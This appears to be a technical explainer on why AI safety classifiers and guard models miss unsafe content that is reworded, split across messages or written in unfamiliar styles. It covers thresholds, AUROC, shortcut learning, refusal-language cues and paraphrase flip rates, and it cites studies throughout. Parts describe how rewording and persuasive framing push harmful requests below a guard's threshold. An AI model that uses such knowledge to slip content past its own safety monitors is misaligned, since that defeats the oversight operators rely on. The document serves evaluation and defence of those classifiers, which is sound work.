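# Why AI safety classifiers miss reworded, divided and low-resource-language content

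## How a safety classifier turns text into a decision

A safety classifier, or guard model, is trained to detect unsafe requests to an AI system and unsafe replies from it. It is separate from the model that answers. Developers already train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers in case that training fails. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers as a primary line of defense for its own and other companies' language models. However, classifiers are known to do worse on text unlike the examples they learned from. A classifier that catches a request in plain English may miss the same request when a user puts it in unfamiliar words, divides it over several messages, or writes it in a language for which hardly any labelled examples exist.

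### What it reads and what it returns

A developer can place a classifier in front of the model, behind it, or both. A classifier in front reads the user's message before the model writes anything, and its verdict can help decide whether to allow, block, log, reroute or escalate the request (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). A classifier behind the model reads the reply. The two jobs differ because users mostly ask for things and models mostly provide them. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines them as separate tasks for one classifier, with a differently worded instruction for each. *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) does much the same. Its input instruction is to judge whether the user's text contains or seeks forbidden content, while its output instruction is to judge only the chatbot's text, with the user's message as context.

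Some newer classifiers can check a reply while it is still being generated. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that classifies a whole text and another that classifies the text after every token (a word or word fragment), so an operator can stop a reply partway through. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason in writing before they answer, includes a guard that can also classify the written reasoning.

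A safety classifier usually returns a short answer. Llama Guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a line naming the violated categories. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context or on whose policy applies. The operator then decides how to act on the answer, and that choice affects how errors are counted. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). It counts a case as flagged only if the service recommends some action, such as review by a moderator, so a harmful message that the service only records is a miss.

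Operators also chain classifiers. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and passes it to a slower model that reasons about the policy. Content the fast stage misses never reaches the slower model, so the fast stage has to err on the side of picking out too much.

### From word lists to guard models

The oldest filters compare a message with a list of forbidden words. They can flag harmless messages, because "kill" occurs both in threats and in questions about how to stop a computer program. Later filters learned from examples instead. According to *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), early work on hate speech and abuse in social media used conventional machine-learning classifiers of this kind.

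Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, is the best known of the learned scorers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that it closes at the end of 2026. The API takes a short text on its own, with no information about who is speaking to whom, and returns a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. This worked tolerably for newspaper comments but poorly for chatbots, and Inan and colleagues list the reasons: the existing services did not distinguish the user's role from the model's, each enforced one fixed policy, developers could not retrain them, and their underlying models were small.

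Meta released its own classifier in December 2023. It fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 10,500 labelled prompts and replies. The policy goes into the input as plain text, so an operator can change the categories without retraining. According to *Opir* (2026), most later guards follow the same template, in which a language model is fine-tuned to write out a verdict and the policy is part of its prompt. ShieldGemma and WildGuard followed in 2024. Qwen3Guard, in October 2025, used more than 1.19 million examples and covered 119 languages. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, from the same period, learn from synthetic text generated from written rules.

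Designs have since become more varied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy supplied by the developer and reasons about it before answering, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents another reasoning-based guard. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with only 0.3 billion parameters that scores within 1.4 F1 points of the best guard in its comparison. F1 is a single score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually unsafe. In the same comparison, a 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma did substantially worse than several much smaller guards, so size alone does not explain which classifiers work. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform its reasoning model.

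### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Behind the one-word verdict there is a number. In Llama Guard it is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token. ShieldGemma answers the question "does this violate the policy?" with Yes or No, and its score is

$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

where LL is the log-likelihood of the token, T makes the scores more or less extreme, and α pulls them toward one half. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values that the ShieldGemma Team used in its tests, the formula is simply the probability of Yes divided by the probability of Yes or No. If the model gives Yes 0.6 and No 0.2, the score is 0.75. The classifier does this once for each type of harm, and the highest result counts as the score of the text.

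A score of 0.75 means a 75% chance that the text is unsafe only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. Classifiers are often poorly calibrated. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of texts that was half toxic, a mixture unlike any real comment section.

To get a decision, the operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. The miss rate is the share of unsafe texts that the system doesn't flag, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-positive rate, or over-flagging, is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate.

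One threshold may not suit all texts, and the choice can change a classifier's score considerably, as the Qwen3Guard results show. The classifier's strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version gets an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each of seven test sets. An operator has to choose one mode, and either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier in the same table.

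Because most traffic is harmless, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages are unsafe, a classifier with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 750 unsafe messages and 990 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. At a 20% false-positive rate, it would flag 19,800 harmless messages for the same 750 unsafe ones. This is why *SITO* reports precision for assumed shares of harmful content (1%, 5% and 10%) alongside the usual figures.

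Researchers who want to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold often use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random unsafe text scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But AUROC averages over every threshold, including the many that no operator would use. False-positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a classifier that caught no unsafe text at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

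In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) ran several classifiers on the same 670 harmful and 750 harmless English prompts. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had a high AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 (AUROC 0.994) caught 93.2% and WildGuard (AUROC 0.998) caught 99.6%. ShieldGemma's recall was more than 60 percentage points lower than that of either classifier, although its AUROC was less than 0.06 lower.

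ShieldGemma's loss came from hard negatives, which are harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was between 80% and 95% against 500 everyday instructions, depending on the set of harmful prompts, but only between 15% and 31% against 250 hard negatives. The classifier gave high scores to harmful prompts but also to many hard negatives, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging the hard negatives missed most of the harmful prompts. The exact figure for all 750 harmless prompts should be read with caution, because 1% of them is only seven or eight prompts, and these determine the threshold. Hard negatives also made up a third of the harmless set, surely a larger share than in ordinary use. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting recall at a low false-positive rate alongside AUROC and stating which harmless texts were used.

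*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reflects a similar view. It computes the area under the curve with the false-positive axis on a logarithmic scale, which stretches the low end, on the grounds that this is the region that matters in deployment. The curve can be steep there. In *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests guards on financial, medical and legal prompts, Aegis-Guard-D caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate and 75.4% at 5%.

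### Three ways to miss

A developer cannot tell from low recall alone what to fix. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve around 0 and those of unsafe texts a bell curve around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1) and N(3,1). (Scores need not lie between 0 and 1.) A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and 75% recall, and the AUROC is 0.98. The table shows three things that can happen when the classifier is used on different texts with the same threshold.

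| | Harmless scores | Unsafe scores | False positives at 2.33 | Recall at 2.33 | AUROC | False positives at 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | N(0,1) | N(3,1) | 1% | 75% | 0.98 | 1% |
| Score shift | N(−1,1) | N(2,1) | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 | 1% |
| Loss of separation | N(0,1) | N(1.5,1) | 1% | 20% | 0.86 | 20% |
| Missing information, for half the unsafe texts | N(0,1) | half N(3,1), half N(0,1) | 1% | 38% | 0.74 | 50% |

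In a score shift, the scores of both groups fall by 1. Recall drops by half, but the classifier still ranks texts as well as before, and lowering the threshold by 1, to 1.33, restores the original figures exactly. This fix is simple, but it works only if the operator can tell which texts have shifted. If they are mixed with ordinary traffic and the operator lowers the threshold for every text, the false-positive rate on the ordinary texts rises from 1% to 9%.

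In a similar real case, the classifier changed while the texts stayed the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing a new version. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. This nearly one-way movement is consistent with a general drop in scores at a fixed threshold, but the counts alone can't show whether the prompts kept the same ranking.

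Loss of separation is worse, because the harmless texts score as before while the unsafe ones score closer to them, averaging 1.5. Recall drops to 20%, and restoring it to 75% requires lowering the threshold to about 0.83, which wrongly flags a fifth of all harmless texts. No threshold works well, so the developer needs a classifier that ranks these texts better, which usually requires different training data. The same overlap can occur when harmless texts score too high, as happened with ShieldGemma on the look-alike prompts, where its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86.

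In cases of missing information, the input does not contain whatever makes the text unsafe. An unsafe text and a harmless one may then be the same string of words, so any classifier must give them the same score. In the last row of the table, this is true of half the unsafe texts. Their scores are distributed exactly like those of harmless texts, and raising recall back to 75% would require flagging half of all harmless traffic. Adding earlier messages or the reply to the input helps, whereas a better model or more examples of the same sort will not. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested how well existing guards judged whether an exchange as a whole was unsafe. It measured them by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is again perfect. WildGuard scored 0.041 when given only the prompt and 0.615 when also given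 the response. Llama Guard's score rose from 0.037 to 0.252. Neither guard was trained on that study's definition of an unsafe exchange, which may partly explain why the higher scores are still so far from 1.

Recall is almost the same for the score shift (37%) and for missing information (38%), but a new threshold fixes only the score shift. A developer can't tell the two problems apart from recall alone. They also have to look at how the classifier ranks the texts, and then at the texts themselves.

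Distributional evasion is one broad cause of misses, in which unsafe content gets a low score because the classifier's training data contained few similar texts. It doesn't have to be deliberate. Someone who writes in dialect or uses last month's slang can produce such text without knowing that a classifier exists, and the classifier can't tell this apart from a deliberate attempt. Both cases result from distribution shift, a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it meets in use, which can cause a score shift, a loss of separation, or both. Missing information is a separate problem, since it would remain even if the training data covered everything.

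Thin data matter so much because most classifiers learn their policy from examples. In the traditional method, as OpenAI explains it, the classifier is not trained on the written rules. It infers a rule from labeled texts, based on what the unsafe ones have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. When examples are few, little constrains that rule. The first Llama Guard gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Its AUPRC was 0.945 on held-out prompts from its own dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat, though part of that drop reflects ToxicChat's different definition of unsafe rather than unfamiliar text. Inan and colleagues made no guarantees about other languages, because all of their fine-tuning examples were in English.

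## What classifiers learn from their training data

### Average error and unfamiliar text

During training, a loss function compares the classifier's score for each labelled text with the label and returns a number, which is close to zero for a confident correct score and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the average of these numbers small:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

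Here n is the number of training texts, f(x) is the score for text x, y is its label and ℓ is the loss. If the texts are a random sample from some distribution P, this average approximates the expected loss under P. The operator, however, cares about the expected loss under Q, the distribution of texts in use:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

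where p and q are the probabilities of a labelled text under P and Q. The fraction is a weight. A kind of text that is a hundred times as common in use as in training counts a hundred times as much for the operator as it did in training. If P does not contain that kind of text at all, p is zero and the second expression breaks down. A low training loss is then compatible with any behaviour on such texts, good or bad.

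Suppose a classifier gets 2% of ordinary texts wrong and 60% of texts in some unusual style. If that style makes up 0.1% of the training data, the overall error rate is 2.06%, and correcting every mistake on the unusual texts would lower it by only 0.06 percentage points. If the style makes up 30% of the texts the classifier has to label in use, the error rate is 19.4%.

The usual test doesn't reveal this problem, because developers often split one collection at random into training and test parts, so both come from P. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this method with a stricter one, which leaves out one whole dataset at a time, trains on the rest and tests on the missing one. It used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some prompts were harmless, and others were harmful requests or attempts to manipulate a model. The classifiers were probes, which read a language model's internal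 activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). A probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with the stricter method. Probes on three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points. The stricter figure combines scores from separately trained probes, which may not use the same scale, so part of the drop could come from that mismatch. But accuracy on single datasets fell too, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%.

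### Shortcuts

The probes trained on Fomin's collection may have learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that reveals a prompt's source, such as the layout of an email, also reveals its label. Using the same kind of activations, a separate classifier identified the right dataset for 89% of prompts.

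In shortcut learning, a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a text unsafe. Suppose an alarming word occurs in 90% of the unsafe training texts and 2% of the harmless ones. If the two groups are equally large, a rule that flags only the texts containing that word is right 94% of the time. Nothing in training steers the classifier away from such a rule, since the rule lowers the average loss just as recognizing actual harm would.

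Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, apparently because other features made up for them. The gap also appeared in datasets that contained both classes. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and one reduced it by 1.75 points.

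Experiments that change one feature at a time give more direct evidence. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate well-known sets of harmful requests from ordinary ones, with accuracies above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored above 95% on most of the same data. The researchers then had a language model turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a request for dangerous instructions might become a request for a recipe. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When Wang and colleagues also changed the form of the harmless versions, on two of the four sets, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The form of the requests had evidently been enough to cause false alarms.

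Fine-tuned guards have similar weaknesses. According to *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025), they often depend too heavily on keywords that happen to go with a label in the training data, and they do much worse when the keywords change. This can make them miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) examines a classifier trained to describe the user's intent as well as label the prompt. On the test set WildGuardTest, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts it missed, and its descriptions of those prompts tended to repeat their cover stories. On harmless prompts with alarming words, it often described the intent correctly but still labeled the prompt harmful.

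Classifiers that read replies can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat refusal language as a sign that a reply is safe. Developers often collect safe replies from models that refuse harmful requests, and unsafe replies from models without safety training. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. Such data contain almost no evidence that refusal language and harmful content can occur in the same reply. Feng and colleagues found that refusal language did make several guards miss harmful replies. The effect was much weaker in guards trained on Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 safe replies that, for example, explain a danger or offer other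 help. Suppressing a small set of components inside the affected guards removed about 79% of the misses caused by refusal language, without retraining.

Length seems to be a weaker cue than vocabulary. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.566. On four of seven public benchmarks, a model that counted how often each word appeared, and never saw the rule, scored between about 0.90 and 0.98. A high score on those four benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a detector applied the rule.

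### Hard negatives and matched pairs

A developer can expose a shortcut by testing on texts where the shortcut points to the wrong label. If the shortcut is alarming words, the developer can use harmless prompts that contain them, called hard negatives. XSTest, a common test set, includes 250 such prompts, and the probes of Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. Some classifiers do well on XSTest. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard with an F1 of 92.91, higher than the much larger Llama Guard 3's.

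Doing well on XSTest doesn't guarantee good results on other hard negatives. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in similar wording. For each of five language models, the probe used the difference between the average activations for harmful and for harmless requests, taken from broad, separate collections, as a direction. A text's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on broad test data, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs. An earlier version of the paper, with three models and 163 pairs, reported an even larger fall, to between 0.590 and 0.690.

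Schwarz chose thresholds that would catch about 95% of the harmful requests in the broad data. At those thresholds, the probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, but between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs. An operator who had checked only XSTest would have expected almost no false positives.

In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. But the harmless request in one pair often scored higher than the harmful request in another, presumably because the topic shifts both scores in a pair by a large amount. The scores therefore separated harmful from harmless requests poorly across pairs. Even thresholds chosen on other matched pairs gave error rates of 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

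Two classifiers that used only word and character counts did worse still on the pairs. Their AUROC fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data to 0.535 and 0.567, little better than guessing. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough for a perfect score on the broad test. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme case, in which the AUROC of probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed telltale words. An AUROC that low means the probes usually gave harmless prompts higher harm scores than harmful ones.

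Language models wrote Schwarz's pairs, and no second person checked the labels. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but found that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of pairs, so some pairs differ in more than their purpose.

Sadhu and colleagues extended the matching by crossing two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. None of the fast detectors they tried could reliably combine the rule with the scenario, although step-by-step reasoning could. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the rule in these tests, so their failure is unsurprising. Another guard, which does receive the rule, correctly cited the position of the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdicts hardly changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

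### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Young took 1,300 of them from public collections and created the other 145 for the study, most of which are harmful requests whose purpose is less obvious than in the public sets. The table gives accuracy, the share of prompts that received the expected verdict, for the nine guards whose results Young breaks down this way.

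| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
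| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but also the largest drop, 57 points. The margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't explain a drop that large.

However, the public set also has a much larger share of harmless prompts (500, or 38%) than the new set (10, or 7%). A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore score much higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. Young's totals imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones (the ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts). Its 26-point drop thus comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmless and harmful prompts. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation gives about 90%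 on the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% on the harmful new ones, so most of its drop comes from catching a smaller share of harmful prompts.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost the least accuracy, and Young describes it as the best at generalising. But it got only about half of either set right, so it had little accuracy to lose. It labelled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts as safe and got 49.9% right, which leaves more than a third with neither verdict. Young's software presumably could not read those outputs as classifications. This guard and Nemotron-Safety-8B sometimes responded to a prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

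Young suspects benchmark contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test prompts. A contaminated guard may recognise a prompt without being able to judge a similar one. But Young infers this from the gap, without direct evidence, and acknowledges that distribution shift, overfitting to the style of public prompts or real differences in ability could also explain the gap. Fomin's probes lost up to 25 points of accuracy on a dataset merely because their training data no longer included other prompts from the same source, so a large gap can arise without any leaked test prompts.

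The new prompts also differ in type from the public ones, and the single author who devised them may have favoured types that seemed likely to succeed. Error rates varied by type within the public set too, averaging between 9% and 28% across all ten guards for the categories of one benchmark, but around 55% for two other collections. To separate contamination from difficulty, a study would need new prompts that differ from the public ones only in being unpublished.

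Even a well-designed new test set gives only partial evidence. For question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) finds that unfamiliar test sets vary widely in how well they expose shortcuts. Young's figures still show that Qwen3Guard's accuracy on public prompts poorly predicted its recall on less obvious requests.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

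Developers can discourage a shortcut by training the classifier on examples where the shortcut fails. A counterfactual pair is two texts with the same topic and much the same vocabulary, one with harmful intent and one with harmless intent. A classifier that uses only topic and vocabulary has to give both texts the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. If such pairs make up 10% of the training data, relying on the shortcut adds 5 percentage points to the training error, and a classifier that uses some other feature can achieve a lower loss.

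The method comes from general language research. Kaushik and colleagues introduced it in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), where they revised existing texts just enough to change the correct label. One task was to decide how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. A model that saw only the hypothesis was still right 69% of the time on the standard test. The next table shows how accuracy depended on the training data.

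| Training examples | Original test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the training set fixed at 8,300 examples, including revised texts raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points and lowered accuracy on the original test by about 4. Training on sixty times as many original examples raised accuracy on revised premises by only 10 points. But the large original set did best on revised hypotheses, so training on pairs of original and revised texts doesn't always work better than training on a larger amount of ordinary data.

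Gardner and colleagues extended the idea to testing in 2020 with contrast sets, which are made by changing test examples slightly so that the correct label changes. Developers of guard models have since used pairs for training. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs every harmful subcategory in its data with a harmless counterpart.

Training safety probes on matched pairs has given promising results. Schwarz's classifiers, trained this way, had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on other pairs from the same set and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets. In a pilot study, *The Illusion of Intent* also found that paired training helped probes distinguish prompts with the same vocabulary.

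A classifier trained on pairs of harmful and harmless requests can learn new shortcuts from the pairs. Schwarz's word-count classifier had been close to guessing on the pairs, but reached 0.955 after training on them. The harmful and harmless requests must still have differed in their typical words, so the other classifiers' high scores don't prove that they had learned to recognise intent. In the earlier version of the paper, classifiers trained on pairs flagged 80% to 100% of harmless XSTest prompts at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs. Developers therefore need to include ordinary harmless texts and other hard negatives in the training data alongside the pairs. They can also run a word-count classifier on the pairs beforehand to measure how well word choice alone distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

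Another approach is to change the training objective instead of the data. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) attributes shortcuts partly to the usual practice of training guards to predict only a label, because a few telling words may be enough to predict it. Its guard learns to model the text under each label, so every token contributes to the training loss, and then chooses the label that better explains the text. It had the best average rank on seven safety benchmarks that it had not trained on, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts with alarming words. Its calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard.

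## How rewording changes a classifier's score

A paraphrase can change a text's vocabulary and form without changing its meaning, so a classifier that relies on either may score the two versions differently. Ordinary tests rarely show this. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) reports that developers mostly evaluate guards by their overall rates on fixed sets of harmful and harmless texts, and seldom check whether a guard gives conflicting results for paraphrases of the same request.

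### How often a paraphrase changes the verdict

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran such a check on guards that judge a chatbot's replies, extending an earlier workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*. In their opening example, a guard gives opposite verdicts to two refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scores 0.02, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scores 0.59, which is above the threshold of 0.5. (Pinneri and Louizos report the probability that a reply is safe. One minus that probability gives a score on the usual scale, where higher means more likely unsafe.)

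The word "unsafe" may by itself raise a classifier's score. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave several guard models a single space as the prompt, then only the word "unsafe". The first Llama Guard's score rose from 0.25 to 0.82, and Llama Guard 3's from 0.10 to 0.47.

To measure the problem on a larger scale, Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, generated a reply to each prompt, rephrased the reply several times, and checked whether each paraphrase had kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos dropped the paraphrases that failed and ran six guards on the rest. They then calculated the label flip rate, the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Because one changed verdict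 is enough, the rate also rises with the number of paraphrases per reply.

The table gives the flip rates by the score of the original reply.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0.75 or more) | Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.25 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
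| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising because a small change in score is enough to cross the threshold. The flips in the first column are more worrying because a paraphrase moved the score from at least 0.75 to below 0.5.

However, the first column probably rests on very few replies. The paper gives only percentages, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14, 38.9% is 7 out of 18 and 53.12% is 17 out of 32. If the group had 14 replies, the margin of error on 35.71% would run from about 16% to 61%, and the differences between guards in this column would mean little. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 replies, so nearly all replies must have been in the confidently safe band.

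Flips also can't be counted as errors, because nobody labelled these replies by hand and a flip includes a correct verdict, as when a guard flags one wording of a refusal and passes another. Between 59% and 80% of the replies that a guard flagged had a paraphrase that it passed, while only 0.5% to 4.3% of the replies it passed had a paraphrase that it flagged. Chance variation alone would produce some of this asymmetry. When almost every reply scores low, a high score is often due to chance features of the wording, and other wordings of the same reply score low.

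Some of the paraphrases may not have been true paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. That share rose to 92% when they counted only the judge's most confident answers, but the judge then found less than 7% of the equivalent pairs. Most of the wrongly accepted pairs had ratings just below 4, and sentences written as paraphrases are presumably closer in meaning than these pairs were. But one of the published examples replaces "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorized people in. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the change in meaning may justify part of that drop.

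Two further sets avoid this weakness because people wrote and checked them. Each contains 15 to 18 wordings of the same reply, either a refusal to answer or agreement with the user. Llama Guard 3 8B correctly gave every refusal a low average score, about 0.04 or less. But in individual conversations, replacing one refusal with another changed the score by as much as 0.99.

### Ranking and verdict

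The flip rate records only whether a score crossed the threshold, so it can't distinguish a score shift from a loss of separation.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) provides the figures to tell these cases apart for Llama Guard 3 8B. Its test set has 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, all reworded to look more like the opposite class. The guard's AUROC on plain requests was 1.000. No type of rewording lowered the AUROC by more than 0.03 when the requests were compared with plain requests of the opposite class. The verdicts changed far more. The guard flagged only 11% of the persuasively framed harmful requests whose plain versions it flagged.

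An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose harmless requests score around 0 and plainly worded harmful ones around 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.9. Recall is 98%, and the AUROC is practically 1. If rewording lowers the average harmful score to 2.66, recall drops to 11%, but the AUROC only drops to 0.97. The reworded requests still score higher than almost all harmless ones, but most fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 would raise recall to 63% at a 1% false-positive rate.

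This pattern suggests that rewording shifts the scores, and Mishra and colleagues also attribute the misses to the threshold. They found a similar pattern in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. Jev's AUROC on the whole reworded set was 0.90, higher than Llama Guard 3's, but the persuasive framing changed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form.

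In a pure score shift, however, the scores of harmless texts fall along with those of harmful ones. The drop of 0.03 can't show whether this happened, because it came from comparing reworded harmful requests with plain harmless ones. When Mishra and colleagues used reworded requests for both classes, Llama Guard 3's AUROC was only 0.81, and the scores of the harmless requests had risen. A threshold that flagged about 1% of plain harmless requests flagged 37% of reworded harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to catch reworded harmful requests would therefore cause more false alarms on harmless requests that sound alarming or have an unusual form. How many more depends on how common such requests are.

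The same study includes a monitor whose ranking did fail. Latent Guard, which reads a language model's activations at the end of the user's request, had a median AUROC of 0.62 on the reworded set across 15 language models. Mishra and colleagues also gave harmful and harmless requests the same elaborate wrapping and added each monitor's miss rate to its false-positive rate. Flagging at random gives a sum of 1. Latent Guard's sum was between 0.78 and 0.96, and a new threshold would only have traded misses for false positives, or the reverse. Llama Guard 3's sum was 0.50.

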